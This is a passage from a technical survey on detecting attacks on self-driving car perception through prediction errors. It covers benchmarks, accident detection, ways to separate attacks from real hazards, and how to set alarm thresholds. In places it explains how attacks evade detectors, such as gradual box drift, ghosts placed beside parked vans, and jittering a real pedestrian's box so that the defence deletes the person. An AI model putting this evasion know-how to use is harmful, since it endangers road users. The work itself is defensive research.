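| Argoverse 2, Xu and colleagues | 6 s | 4.08 m | 1.17 m (k = 6) | 13% |
| nuScenes, *SAIL* | 6 s | 6.45 m | 2.42 m (k = 5) | 50% |
| nuScenes, vehicles only, *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* | 3 s | 1.59 m | not reported | not reported |

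*SAIL* (2026) presents a forecaster for rare and difficult situations. The nuScenes prediction data has two positions per second (*SHARP*, 2026), so the six predicted steps in the last row cover 3 seconds.

On Argoverse 2, the error of a single forecast is about 3.5 times that of the best of six forecasts. Other models give similar results. The lowest single-forecast error in the comparison by Xu and colleagues was 3.74 metres, from an earlier model called DeMo.

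Errors are much smaller at shorter horizons. On the Argoverse 2 validation data, Xu and colleagues report a best-of-six error of 0.20 metres at 1.5 seconds, 0.44 at 3 seconds, 0.78 at 4.5 seconds and 1.17 at 6 seconds. They do not give single-forecast errors for the shorter horizons.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo recorded with its own vehicles, allows a comparison between types of road user. Demmler, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction*, tested several versions of a forecaster on it. These are the best-of-six final errors for the version that combines fixed goal points with goal points from the road map:

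| Road user | 3 s | 5 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.61 m | 1.32 m | 2.55 m |
| Cyclists | 0.59 m | 1.17 m | 2.36 m |
| Pedestrians | 0.31 m | 0.64 m | 1.21 m |

Newer leaderboard results in *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) are similar. Averaged over the three horizons, the error was 1.40 metres for vehicles, 1.41 for cyclists and 0.71 for pedestrians. Under Waymo's definition of a miss, the miss rate was 17% for cyclists, 11% for vehicles and 8% for pedestrians.

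Pedestrians have the smallest errors mainly because they are slow. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 11 metres in 8 seconds, so an error of 1.21 metres is 11% of the distance. A car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time, and an error of 2.55 metres is about 2% of the distance. Because pedestrians are also narrow, a forecast half a metre off can miss a person completely but still overlap most of a car. This may partly explain 3D-TC2's weak match for pedestrians and cyclists.

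The errors also depend on what the road user is doing and where. Xu and colleagues separated 3,007 cases in which a road user's heading changed by at least 45 degrees. The best-of-six error was 1.99 metres in these cases and 1.07 metres in the rest, and the miss rates were 28% and 12%, respectively.

The researchers also ran their forecaster on Argoverse 1 without retraining it. The error at 3 seconds was 1.24 metres, almost three times the 0.44 metres on Argoverse 2. Some of the increase probably comes from the data, since Argoverse 1 has a shorter history and they had to derive speed and heading from the recorded positions. A car's prediction error could rise by a similar amount when it drives into an unfamiliar city with noisier tracks.

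### A few very large errors

A detector's false alarms come from the largest prediction errors, and an average doesn't show how large those are. In the nuScenes test of *SAIL*, the best-of-five error averaged 2.42 metres overall, but 10.72 metres in the worst 5% of cases and 17.21 metres in the worst 1%. The worst 5% account for about 22% of the total error.

If the errors were Gaussian in both directions with the same average length of 2.42 metres, the worst 1% would average about 6.4 metres. The real errors have a much heavier tail, so a threshold that assumes Gaussian errors, such as the Kalman limit of 9.21, can produce many more false alarms than the formula predicts. The real errors are also those of the best of five forecasts, so a detector that relied on a single forecast would see larger ones.

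The largest errors mostly do not come from dangerous moments, when an alarm might be useful even without an attack. *SAIL* compares the 5% of cases that a baseline model predicted worst with the 5% that had the highest collision risk, which depends on how soon two road users would collide. Of the cases in either group, 1.4% were in both, compared with about 2.6% expected for two random selections of 5%. Average errors were still higher when collision risk was high.

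### Braking, cut-ins and pedestrians

A constant-velocity forecast assumes that every road user will keep their current speed and direction, so its large errors come from changes in either. If the car ahead starts to brake with deceleration a, it falls short of its predicted position by ½·a·t² after t seconds. If a road user starts to move sideways at speed v, the error is v·t.

| Event | 0.1 s | 1 s | 3 s |
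|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² | 0.015 m | 1.5 m | 13.5 m |
| Car cuts in, moving sideways at 1 m/s | 0.1 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| Pedestrian steps off the kerb at 1.5 m/s | up to 0.15 m | up to 1.5 m | up to 4.5 m |

A deceleration of 3 m/s² is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The 13.5-metre error applies only if the car was initially travelling at 9 metres per second (32 km/h) or more, so that it brakes for the full 3 seconds. The pedestrian's errors are upper limits because a person who has been standing still needs a moment to reach walking speed.

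*SceneMiner* (2026) reports a similar pattern on nuScenes for a forecaster that builds on a constant-velocity assumption. Pedestrian errors grew roughly in proportion to the prediction horizon, while vehicle errors grew faster. The paper attributes the faster growth to curved paths, which a constant velocity cannot represent, and curvature affects fast vehicles most.

A learned forecaster can anticipate some of these events. For example, it can learn that cars slow down before a sharp bend. But sudden manoeuvres remain harder to predict than normal driving. *SAIL* gives final errors by manoeuvre:

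| Manoeuvre | 1 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.10 m | 0.29 m |
| Abrupt deceleration | 0.18 m | 0.46 m |
| Abrupt lane change | 0.24 m | 0.56 m |

These errors appear to be for the best of 25 predicted paths, which would explain why they are so small. Even so, abrupt lane changes had about twice the error of normal driving.

The errors also last for different lengths of time. While a car keeps braking at a steady rate, every new constant-velocity forecast is wrong by the same ½·a·t², because each one assumes the braking has just ended. In a cut-in, the error disappears once the tracker has estimated the car's sideways speed, then returns when the car straightens out in its new lane.

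### How far ahead should a detector predict?

Short prediction horizons are better for detecting sudden jumps, because ordinary manoeuvres cause little error over them. If an attacker suddenly moves a car's bounding box 3 metres to the side, the error at 0.1 seconds is 30 times that of the cut-in and 200 times that of the braking car. At 3 seconds, the same jump is no larger than the cut-in's error and less than a quarter of the braking car's.

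A gradual attack also produces smaller prediction errors over short horizons. Suppose an attacker makes a car's box drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, much as in the camouflage attack of Ju and colleagues. After 0.1 seconds, the drift is 0.05 metres, far below the 0.91-metre limit in the earlier Kalman filter example. Each new error stays just as small because the tracker follows the false position. A 3-second forecast made just before the attack began can have an error of 1.5 metres.

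That error is large enough to stand out from sensor noise, but not from the errors that ordinary traffic produces. A real cut-in at 1 metre per second produces twice the error of this drift at every horizon, so predicting further ahead never makes the drift look more unusual than a cut-in. If the score combines errors along and across the road, a longer horizon makes the drift harder to distinguish from ordinary braking, because braking errors grow with the square of the time while the drift's error grows only in proportion to it.

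A detector could store forecasts of several ages and check the error of each against its own threshold. A forecast from 0.1 seconds ago would catch jumps, and one from 1 or 2 seconds ago would catch the faster drifts. This needs little extra computation because the car has already made the forecasts, but each added comparison could raise another false alarm.

Benchmarks give little guidance on this choice. *Closing the Loop* (2025) points out that prediction challenges require only one prediction per road user in each scenario, whereas a car predicts continuously as it drives. The challenges therefore do not measure whether successive forecasts agree. A forecaster that switches between "straight on" and "right turn" from one frame to the next could produce a series of errors even if the car it is tracking drives smoothly.

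### Measuring surprise in real traffic

Researchers at Waymo have tried to measure how surprising other drivers' behaviour is, and their scores are close to those an attack detector would use. Engström and colleagues (2022) proposed that a driver's response to a developing conflict depends on the build-up of surprising evidence. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) then used a learned motion forecaster to calculate surprise in recordings from Waymo's vehicles.

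The forecaster outputs several weighted paths with Gaussian uncertainty, which together give a probability density P for a road user's position. The simplest score, surprisal, works like the negative-log score in the previous section. However, even the most likely outcome can have high surprisal if the forecast is vague.

For example, suppose a forecast for a car's sideways position has a standard deviation of 3 metres. If the car ends up exactly where the forecast is centred, the negative log density is still 2.0. That is almost as high as the 2.3 for the unexpected lane change in the previous section's example. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues correct this with a score they call Residual Information:

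R(x) = ln(max P / P(x)),

where x is the observed position and max P is the highest density anywhere in the forecast. The most likely outcome now always scores zero. The car at the centre of the vague forecast scores 0, and the lane change scores 2.5.

Another group of scores compares two forecasts for the same future moment, one made before the latest observations and one made after. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between them. Like the KL score of a world model, it can be high even when nothing surprising has happened. If a car on a motorway has its indicator on, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to turn it off. Both are plausible, but evidence for either one changes the forecast and raises the score.

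The researchers therefore designed a score called Antithesis, which counts only outcomes that were unlikely under the earlier forecast and have since become more likely. It can react early, because hard braking changes a car's predicted future position before it much affects the current one.

In tests on two real events, the surprise scores had clear peaks during sudden manoeuvres. In one event, a car cut in front of another vehicle. In the other, a car braked abruptly in the middle of a right turn, and the vehicle behind had to respond. Neither event involved an attack, so both peaks would be potential false alarms for an attack detector.

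With Antithesis, comparing the latest forecast with an older one instead of a more recent one produced higher peaks that started earlier. How far ahead the two forecasts looked had no consistent effect.

The researchers chose these two events because they were surprising, and they do not report how often similar peaks occur in normal driving. They also point out that many surprising events are irrelevant, such as a car stopping on a parallel road or a pedestrian crossing a path in a nearby park. A detector that scores every visible road user would also react to these events, unless it first identified which road users could affect the car.

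### How well do errors separate unusual from normal driving?

Two studies from Mercedes-Benz and university researchers report false alarm rates. Both test whether a detector can recognise abnormal driving, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, and neither includes attacks on perception.

*Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2021) presents the MAAD dataset, in which human players drove two simulated vehicles on a two-lane highway. The dataset has 113 normal scenes and 33 abnormal ones, with three examples of each of 11 kinds of bad driving. The detectors trained on 80 normal scenes, then classified each time step of the remaining 66 scenes as normal or abnormal, using 1.5-second segments.

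The constant-velocity detector estimates a vehicle's speed and direction from its first two positions in a segment. It then extrapolates the remaining positions and uses the squared prediction error as its anomaly score. The best method overall uses a network to compress the paths of both vehicles and measures how rare the result is compared with normal training data, without making a forecast.

*A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) describes R-U-MAAD, the same group's more realistic follow-up test. Its detectors trained on more than 200,000 real urban sequences from Argoverse 1. For the test, the researchers replayed real traffic in a simulator while a person drove one of the cars, either normally or in one of 13 abnormal ways. This produced 80 abnormal sequences and 80 normal ones, which included braking, accelerating,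 turning and changing lanes.

| Result | MAAD, simulated highway | R-U-MAAD, urban traffic |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, constant velocity | 83% | 72% |
| AUROC, best method | 86% | 77% |
| False alarm rate, constant velocity | 75% | 81% |
| False alarm rate, best method | 50% | 76% |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal time steps that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal time steps. In MAAD, a detector with an AUROC of 86% raised an alarm in half of all normal time steps. The AUROC can be high despite this because it averages over all thresholds, while catching the last few abnormal time steps requires a threshold so low that much of normal driving exceeds it.

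The urban results are worse still. About 20% of the labelled time steps in R-U-MAAD were abnormal. At a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 76%, only about 24% of alarms would be correct, hardly better than the 20% from raising an alarm at every time step.

The R-U-MAAD detectors that also received the paths of other vehicles, or those paths and a road map, scored about the same as one that used only the target car's path. The researchers suggest that linear forecasts detect only a few anomalies, those with strong acceleration or sharp turns. A car driving smoothly on the wrong side of the road is easy to extrapolate, so the prediction error is small.

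These figures do not carry over directly to attack detection. An attacker who makes a car jump 3 metres in one frame produces a movement that no driver could, so a detector could catch it with a much higher threshold and far fewer false alarms. But an attacker who imitates a plausible manoeuvre creates roughly the problem that these detectors handled badly. An attack detector would also have to stay silent about real wrong-way drivers, which count as successful detections here. (How many alarms per hour a given rate would mean depends on how often the detector makes a decision.)

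### Road users who appear from behind an obstruction

The published errors mostly leave out people and vehicles that have just come into view. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* tested only vehicles with a full history of eight positions, because estimates of speed and turning need enough observations. R-U-MAAD gives no score for the first 15 time steps (1.5 seconds) of a sequence.

A detector that needs 1.5 seconds of history can be too slow on a street with parked cars. Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a van at 1.5 metres per second and comes into view one metre from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The pedestrian reaches the path in about 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 9 metres. The detector would produce its first score after the car had passed or hit the pedestrian.

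When a previously hidden pedestrian first appears, a motion forecaster has no track to extend, and a detector that predicts the whole scene gets the same kind of error as it would for a ghost object, meaning a fake one added by an attacker. The detector could exempt objects that were hidden a moment ago, but an attacker could then add ghosts next to parked vans without being flagged.

Forecasts remain poor for a while after an object is first detected. If each measured position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres along each axis, as in the Kalman filter example, a speed calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart has a standard deviation of 4.2 metres per second, about three times normal walking speed. With positions one second apart, the standard deviation falls to 0.42 metres per second. A Kalman filter accounts for this by starting each track with a large uncertainty, which prevents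 false alarms but also allows a new object to jump around much more than an established one without triggering an alarm.

An object's bounding box can cause further errors as the object comes into view. If a car 4.5 metres long emerges from behind a lorry and the detector boxes only the visible part, the centre of the box starts near the front bumper and shifts back towards the middle of the car. As the visible part grows from 1 metre to the whole car, this shift adds 1.75 metres of apparent movement.

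A hidden pedestrian can cause a large error in predicting another road user's motion, even if that road user has been in full view throughout. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes hard for a pedestrian nobody had seen. The vehicle behind has no warning of the braking, although its forecaster may have predicted the car's motion accurately for the past minute.

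## Can the error distinguish an attack from a real hazard?

Researchers also use prediction errors to detect real crashes in untampered road videos. They train a predictor on normal driving and treat a large error as a sign of a real problem, such as one car hitting another. If real crashes raise the error, a large error alone does not show that someone is attacking the car's perception.

### Predicting where road users will be

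In *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 230 videos of ordinary driving at junctions in the San Francisco Bay Area. The network predicts each road user's bounding box in the next few frames from the current box, the optical flow inside it and a forecast of the camera's own motion. The test set, A3D, contains 1,500 dashcam clips of accidents in East Asia. About 60% of the accidents involve the car carrying the camera.

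They compared three kinds of score:

- Box accuracy measures how much each observed box overlaps with the average of the earlier predictions for that frame. Less overlap gives a higher score.
- Mask accuracy merges all predicted boxes into one silhouette and all observed boxes into another, then compares the two. It does not need a tracker to match individual objects.
- Consistency ignores the latest observation. It takes the predictions for the current frame that the network made at several earlier moments, and measures their standard deviation.

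Suppose a car stays in the same place in the image, and the last five predictions all put its centre at 100 pixels. An attacker then moves its box to 160. Once two of the five predictions use the false position, the five values are 100, 100, 100, 160 and 160, with a standard deviation of about 29 pixels. After five attacked frames, all five values are 160 and the standard deviation is back to zero, so this score fades too.

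Consistency worked best on A3D, with a per-frame AUROC of 60.1%, compared with 54.1% for mask accuracy and 49.7% for box accuracy. The next-frame predictor of Liu and colleagues scored 46.1%, slightly worse than guessing. Crashes disrupt object detection because vehicles twist out of shape and hide one another, and the box accuracy score leaves out every object the tracker has lost. Consistency depends less on the latest detections, but it also produces false alarms. In one clip, a car partly hidden by trees raised the score before anything had happened.

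### Where the error appears in a real crash

Several of the same researchers then built a larger dataset, DoTA, with 4,677 dashcam videos in 18 accident categories. For *When, Where, and What?* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), annotators marked when each accident became inevitable and drew boxes around the road users involved. The detectors in the table trained only on the normal frames before each accident.

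| Detector | AUROC, per frame | STAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction | 67.5% | 24.4% |
| Next-frame prediction, road users only | 64.8% | 42.1% |
| Box prediction, consistency score | 69.2% | 43.3% |
| Frame and box prediction combined | 73.0% | 48.5% |

STAUC is a stricter version of AUROC that also depends on where the error is. It weights each correctly flagged frame by the share of the anomaly score that falls inside the boxes of the road users in the accident. If the whole score fell inside those boxes, STAUC would equal AUROC. The large gap between the two for next-frame prediction means that it often flagged the right frame because of errors outside the boxes, such as on trees.

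Collisions between the camera car and a pedestrian were particularly hard to locate. The combined detector had an AUROC of 70.1% on them but a STAUC of only 35.2%. Yao and colleagues observed that the pedestrian often becomes hidden or disappears soon after the accident begins. An attack that erased a pedestrian from the camera image would produce much the same tracker output.

Accident detection has improved since then. *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models* (2025) reports that large pretrained video networks, after training on DoTA, reached AUROCs of 82% to 87% on another accident dataset, DADA-2000, compared with 72% to 75% for earlier specialised methods. These networks learn to recognise accidents directly instead of measuring a prediction error.

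### Three detectors and a Kalman filter

Each kind of predictor misses certain accidents. A distant collision fills too few pixels to affect a frame predictor much. A box predictor has nothing to score when the car hits a guardrail and no other road user is in view. Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, therefore combined three detectors in a system called Xen:

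- The scene detector predicts the next image from the last four and scores the error with PSNR. It also uses an autoencoder to rebuild the scene's depth and motion. This can catch a car that is abnormally close even if it approached slowly and predictably.
- The interaction detector takes the boxes of two road users over three frames and tries to rebuild both paths together. Two cars closing in on each other without braking should be hard to rebuild, even if each car moves smoothly. To limit the computation, it checks at most 20 pairs, starting with the closest.
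- The behaviour detector predicts each road user's box over the next second and applies the consistency score. It scales the result by the height of the box, since nearby objects naturally move further across the image.

These produce four scores, two of them from the scene detector. Xen standardises each score using its mean and standard deviation in normal driving. A Kalman filter then smooths and averages the four scores, treating them as noisy measurements.

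This smoothing would weaken the brief spike at the start of many attacks. With the filter's published noise settings, a single-frame spike in one score raises the final score by only about 5% of the spike's height.

| Detector | AUROC, all accidents | Camera car involved | Only others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction (Liu and colleagues) | 67.9% | 73.0% | 60.8% |
| Box prediction with consistency score | 65.0% | 64.8% | 65.6% |
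| Xen, scene detector only | 71.4% | 76.7% | 64.5% |
| Xen, scene and interaction detectors | 73.9% | 77.4% | 69.1% |
| Xen, all three detectors | 75.1% | 77.9% | 71.3% |

These are also per-frame results on DoTA, but the test includes videos that the original benchmark left out, such as those with no detected objects. That partly explains why box prediction scores lower here than in the previous table.

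The other change is that, unlike Liu and colleagues, Ji and colleagues did not rescale the scores within each video. They explain their objection with two short videos, each with two normal frames followed by three accident frames:

| Video | Normal frames | Accident frames |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 |
| B | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.6, 2.0, 1.8 |

Every accident frame in video A scores lower than the normal frames in video B, so no single threshold works for both. The AUROC across all ten frames is 75%. Rescaling each video's scores to run from 0 to 1 puts every accident frame above every normal frame and raises the AUROC to 100%. A moving car could not rescale its scores this way, because the highest score may come later in the drive.

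Even without rescaling, full Xen had the best AUROC in this comparison. But its anomaly score also rose when the camera car changed lanes aggressively or drove fast through complex urban areas. Ji and colleagues could not distinguish these increases from those caused by accidents.

Raising the threshold would not separate attacks from crashes either, because a violent crash can produce a larger error than a subtle attack. The detector needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than under the other. For a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

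odds of attack against hazard, after E = odds before E × P(E | attack) / P(E | hazard).

Suppose a large error occurs in 80% of attacks and 40% of sudden hazards. It only doubles the odds of an attack. If another observation occurs in 60% of attacks and 2% of hazards, it multiplies the odds by 30. (The two factors can be multiplied together only if the observations are independent once the cause is known.)

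### Evidence that could separate the two

A car can only accelerate or brake so hard, which limits how wrong a constant-velocity forecast of its position can be. If its acceleration is at most 10 m/s², the forecast can be off by up to 5 centimetres after 0.1 seconds and 5 metres after one second, plus measurement noise. A sideways jump of 3 metres in 0.1 seconds would need an acceleration of 600 m/s², so no driver could have caused it.

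Crashes can also break this limit. A car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and crumples by 0.6 metres decelerates at about 160 m/s². But even a car that stops instantly falls short of its predicted position by at most the distance it would have covered, which at that speed is 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds. A check that allows for collisions could still reject the 3-metre jump, unless the tracker had confused two cars.

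*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* tests a looser version of this check. Its system, HUDSON, gives a language model a text description of nearby objects' labels, positions and speeds over seven frames. It instructs the model to look for sudden changes, objects that are out of place and movements that do not fit an object's speed. In simulation, GPT-4 flagged 97% of attacks that moved a vehicle's box into the car's path, but only 25% of those that moved a pedestrian's box there. People can change direction abruptly, which may make a false movement harder to spot. The same tests produced false alarms in 7 of 100 unattacked scenes, five of them because the road around the car was empty.

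A real object that suddenly appears must have come from somewhere the sensors could not see. Suppose a pedestrian appears in the road 2 metres from the edge of a parked van, and a LiDAR scan 0.1 seconds earlier showed that the space in between was empty. To have come from behind the van, the pedestrian would have had to move at 20 metres per second. If the pedestrian appears only 15 centimetres from the van, normal walking speed is enough.

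Neither Xen nor HUDSON checks for hiding places in this way. The check would help detect ghosts on an open road, but it could not rule out a ghost beside a van. It could also wrongly flag a real pedestrian as a ghost if the earlier scan missed them when they were already in the open.

Comparing the camera with LiDAR can help distinguish an attack from a real hazard. A real pedestrian should usually appear in both. A ghost made with laser pulses should be missing from the camera image, and a patch that makes a camera label a car as a person does not change the car's shape in the LiDAR scan.

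Sensors also disagree when there is no attack. If each of two sensors independently misses 5% of pedestrians per frame, exactly one of them misses a given pedestrian in 9.5% of frames. Disagreement is therefore weak evidence of an attack if it lasts for one frame, and stronger evidence if it persists in conditions where both sensors normally work well.

An error in one output, while everything else about the object remains predictable, suggests an attack or a simple perception mistake rather than a real hazard. When a real car brakes hard, its distance, speed and apparent size all change together, and the drivers behind it may brake too. An attack on the car's label can leave all of these unchanged.

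How far the error spreads across the image is less informative. The STAUC results show that high scores in real accidents often fall on unrelated objects or the background. A bump in the road and an attack on the camera can both disturb the whole image.

Ji and colleagues used the pattern of scores to classify accidents. They assumed that the camera car was involved if the scene scores were higher than the interaction and behaviour scores. This rule correctly classified 67% of accidents that involved the camera car and 58% of those that did not. Nobody in these studies tried to separate attacks from hazards in this way.

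### Combining the evidence

PhySense, from Yu and colleagues, shows how much several weak clues can achieve together. It estimates what an object is without relying on the object detector's label, then raises an alarm if the two disagree. It uses four kinds of evidence:

- The object's size in three dimensions, which it estimates from the camera image.
- The texture of its surface, taken from eight small regions chosen at random, so that a patch is unlikely to cover all of them.
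- Its behaviour over time, such as turning or changing lanes.
- Its interactions with other road users. For example, a driver still keeps a safe distance from the car ahead even if an attacker has made that car look like a pedestrian.

Its statistical model then weighs all four kinds together. Size and texture are especially useful for separating attacks from hazards, because a car that brakes hard keeps the same size and texture.

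The tests covered five object classes and used data from nuScenes, KITTI and the CARLA simulator. PhySense detected at least 99.6% of the attacks in every test and restored the correct label in at least 98%. The false alarm rate was about 5% per object on nuScenes and in CARLA, and zero on KITTI. In a comparison by the same researchers, PercepGuard, which uses only the movement and shape of the box, detected 95.9% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 23%.

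Removing any one kind of evidence made the labels less reliable:

| Evidence used | Correct label restored |
|---|---|
| All four kinds | 98.3% |
| Without interactions | 88.6% |
| Without texture | 87.0% |
| Without behaviour | 83.3% |
| Without size | 70.2% |

Yu and colleagues also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours, with attacks that used printed patches, screens and projectors. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects sometimes blocked the view. Attackers who knew about PhySense rarely evaded it. The most successful strategy disrupted the texture and behaviour analysis, and 12% of the resulting patterns evaded PhySense at least once.

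The paper reports a false negative rate of up to 5.6% on nuScenes, which is inconsistent with the figure of 98% for labels restored by PhySense. It defines a false negative as a wrong label from both the object detector and PhySense, so if PhySense restores 98% of the labels, the rate should be about 2%. PhySense's errors mostly involved confusing cars and trucks, which would seldom change how a vehicle should drive.

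PhySense detects false labels, but not ghosts or missing objects, and the datasets consist mostly of ordinary traffic. Nobody has shown how it performs during a crash, when a vehicle may be on its side, badly deformed and moving unlike any training example. A version that used LiDAR for the three-dimensional boxes was only 85.6% accurate, because the LiDAR detector sometimes missed objects even without an attack.

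### What should the car do after an alarm?

Since some doubt will usually remain, the response has to be tolerable whether or not the alarm is correct.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suspect object | The car may hit a real road user | The car avoids braking for a ghost, but may ignore a real object with a false label |
| Act on the prediction | The car ignores anything the model did not foresee | The car can keep avoiding an object that the attacker has hidden |
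| Slow down | The journey takes slightly longer, and a driver behind may have to brake | The attacker causes some delay, but a collision is less likely or less severe |
| Log the event | The recording takes up storage | The attack continues, but investigators have evidence |

Slowing down also gives the car more time to gather evidence. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an alarm goes off, and it needs half a second to check a second sensor. If it keeps its speed during the check and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 19.0 metres to stop. If it brakes gently at 3 m/s² during the check and then at 8 m/s², it needs 16.2 metres. If the pedestrian turns out to be a ghost, the car has lost only about 5 km/h.

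Hard braking is not always safe, because it can cause a rear-end collision. In one HUDSON test with a false pedestrian, GPT-4 chose to slow down instead of stopping because a vehicle was close behind. HUDSON also slowed unnecessarily in 10 of 100 scenes without an attack. It flagged 90% of the false stop signs but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13% of cases. The paper counts the unnecessary stops as failures, but stopping for a false sign is usually better than driving past a real one.

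(GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 160 metres. The experiments therefore show which decisions it would make, not a system that could control a car in traffic.)

Acting on the prediction worked in Atari games, but on the road its safety depends on whether something has disappeared or appeared. If the car ahead suddenly disappears from perception, the prediction still contains it. HUDSON's decisions were safe in every test in which the attacker removed a vehicle, and in one example GPT-4 changed lanes because it treated the missing vehicle as still there. But if a pedestrian suddenly appears, the predicted road is still empty, so acting on the prediction means ignoring the pedestrian.

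A more cautious planner could avoid both the predicted and the observed positions of objects for a short time. It would keep a vanished car in its plan and brake for a newly detected pedestrian. If a car's bounding box jumped into the next lane, the planner would treat both lanes as occupied. This makes it easier for an attacker to slow the vehicle down, but harder to make it drive into something.

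The car can log data alongside any of these responses. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021) uses video anomalies to decide which driving data to keep, and tests this on a mix of ordinary footage from BDD100K and accidents from DoTA. Investigators could use frames recorded after the alarm, which the car did not have when it had to decide, to check whether a possibly fake pedestrian reached the pavement or vanished in the middle of the road.

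Deleting the suspect object is the most dangerous response because the two possible mistakes have such unequal costs. Let p be the probability that the object is false. Deleting it has the lower expected cost only if

(1 − p) × cost of hitting a real object < p × cost of braking for a false one.

If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, a vehicle should ignore an apparent pedestrian only when the probability that an attack created it exceeds 99.99%. The ratio is lower on a fast motorway, where sudden braking is itself dangerous, but a large prediction error alone would rarely justify such confidence.

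The mistake can also repeat itself. A tracker normally adds a new pedestrian to its history, which makes the next observation less surprising. If the system deletes the pedestrian instead, it keeps predicting an empty road, and every new frame produces another large error. The system could then keep deleting a real person until the car reaches them. An attacker could exploit this by making a real pedestrian's bounding box jitter, so that the defence removes the pedestrian from the car's plan.

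## How is the alarm threshold set, and how many false alarms follow?

A car can slow down for an occasional false alarm, but not for one every minute. The false alarm rate depends on the threshold θ. Developers rarely have recordings of real attacks, so they usually set θ from the anomaly scores of unattacked driving.

### A quantile of clean scores

The simplest method is to record scores during unattacked driving and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. With 10,000 scores sorted from lowest to highest, a threshold just above the 9,500th gives a false alarm rate of 5% per frame if later driving resembles the recording.

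At 10 frames per second, 10,000 scores cover less than 17 minutes. The recording might contain two cars braking hard, or none. A threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.01% would depend on the one or two highest scores, so another 17 minutes of driving could give a very different threshold.

Developers can also control false alarms per drive. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes the highest score from each successful robot run and sets a constant threshold from those maximums. If a car records 100 ten-minute drives and the highest score exceeds θ in five, the false alarm rate is about 5% per drive, or one drive with a false alarm in every 200 minutes of driving. At 10 frames per second, a rate of 5% per frame would mean about 300 false alarms in each drive.

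The false alarm rate also depends on the unit of measurement in real data. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests an alarm meant to predict when drivers will disengage an assistance system. At one setting, the false alarm rate was 5.3% per time interval but 10.0% per window. According to the paper, neither figure is a rate per driving hour.

### Thresholds that depend on the situation

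A single threshold has to suit both an empty motorway and a busy junction. If it is high enough to avoid false alarms at the junction, it misses small but suspicious errors on the motorway.

*Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms that uses a world model, sets a different threshold for each moment of a task:

θ_t = μ_t + q · σ_t.

Here μ_t is the average score at moment t in successful runs, and σ_t is the spread of those scores. To find q, the researchers take the largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t in each calibration run, then take a quantile of those values. With q = 3, a quiet moment with an average of 2 and a spread of 0.5 gets a threshold of 3.5, while a busier moment with an average of 5 and a spread of 2 gets 11. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar threshold for prediction errors, but calls its false alarm level approximate because it omits a correction for the limited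 number of calibration runs.

In a car, speed or road type would have to replace t, preferably taken from a source the attacker does not control. If the camera decides whether the car is at a junction, an attacker who alters the image might also raise the threshold.

The model's predicted uncertainty can also set the threshold, as in the Kalman filter, but only if it is accurate. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts human movement and recalibrates the usual Gaussian limit on separate data, because that limit would be exact only if the errors followed the predicted distribution. In the earlier Kalman example, a score limit of 9.21 allowed a position error of 0.91 metres. If 1% of real clean scores exceeded 16, keeping the false alarm rate at 1% would require a limit of 0.3 × √16 = 1.2 metres.

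### Conformal p-values

Conformal anomaly detection turns each score into a p-value by ranking it among clean scores, as GCP does for neighbouring cars. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1),

where s is the new score and n is the number of calibration scores. The calibration data must be normal, and the model must not have trained on it. The detector raises an alarm when p is at most α, the false alarm rate that the developer is willing to accept.

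This works for any anomaly score, including a poor one. A bad predictor still has a false alarm rate of at most α, but it detects fewer attacks. The errors also don't have to be Gaussian, which is useful because prediction errors in real traffic have heavy tails.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the clean scores and the new score would be equally likely in any order. Video frames break this condition. If a car brakes hard in one frame, it is probably still braking in the next, so high scores come in clusters. An hour of video at 10 frames per second therefore supplies 36,000 scores but much less evidence than 36,000 independent scores would. Conditions also change between drives, so a detector calibrated on dry summer roads may raise far more false alarms in winter.

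One remedy is to calculate one p-value per drive. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for robot runs by reducing each run to a single summary score. The runs must then be exchangeable, but the moments within them need not be. According to the paper, wear, sensor drift or new surroundings can still invalidate the guarantee. A car also cannot wait until the end of a drive to raise an alarm, so it would need a running score, such as the highest so far.

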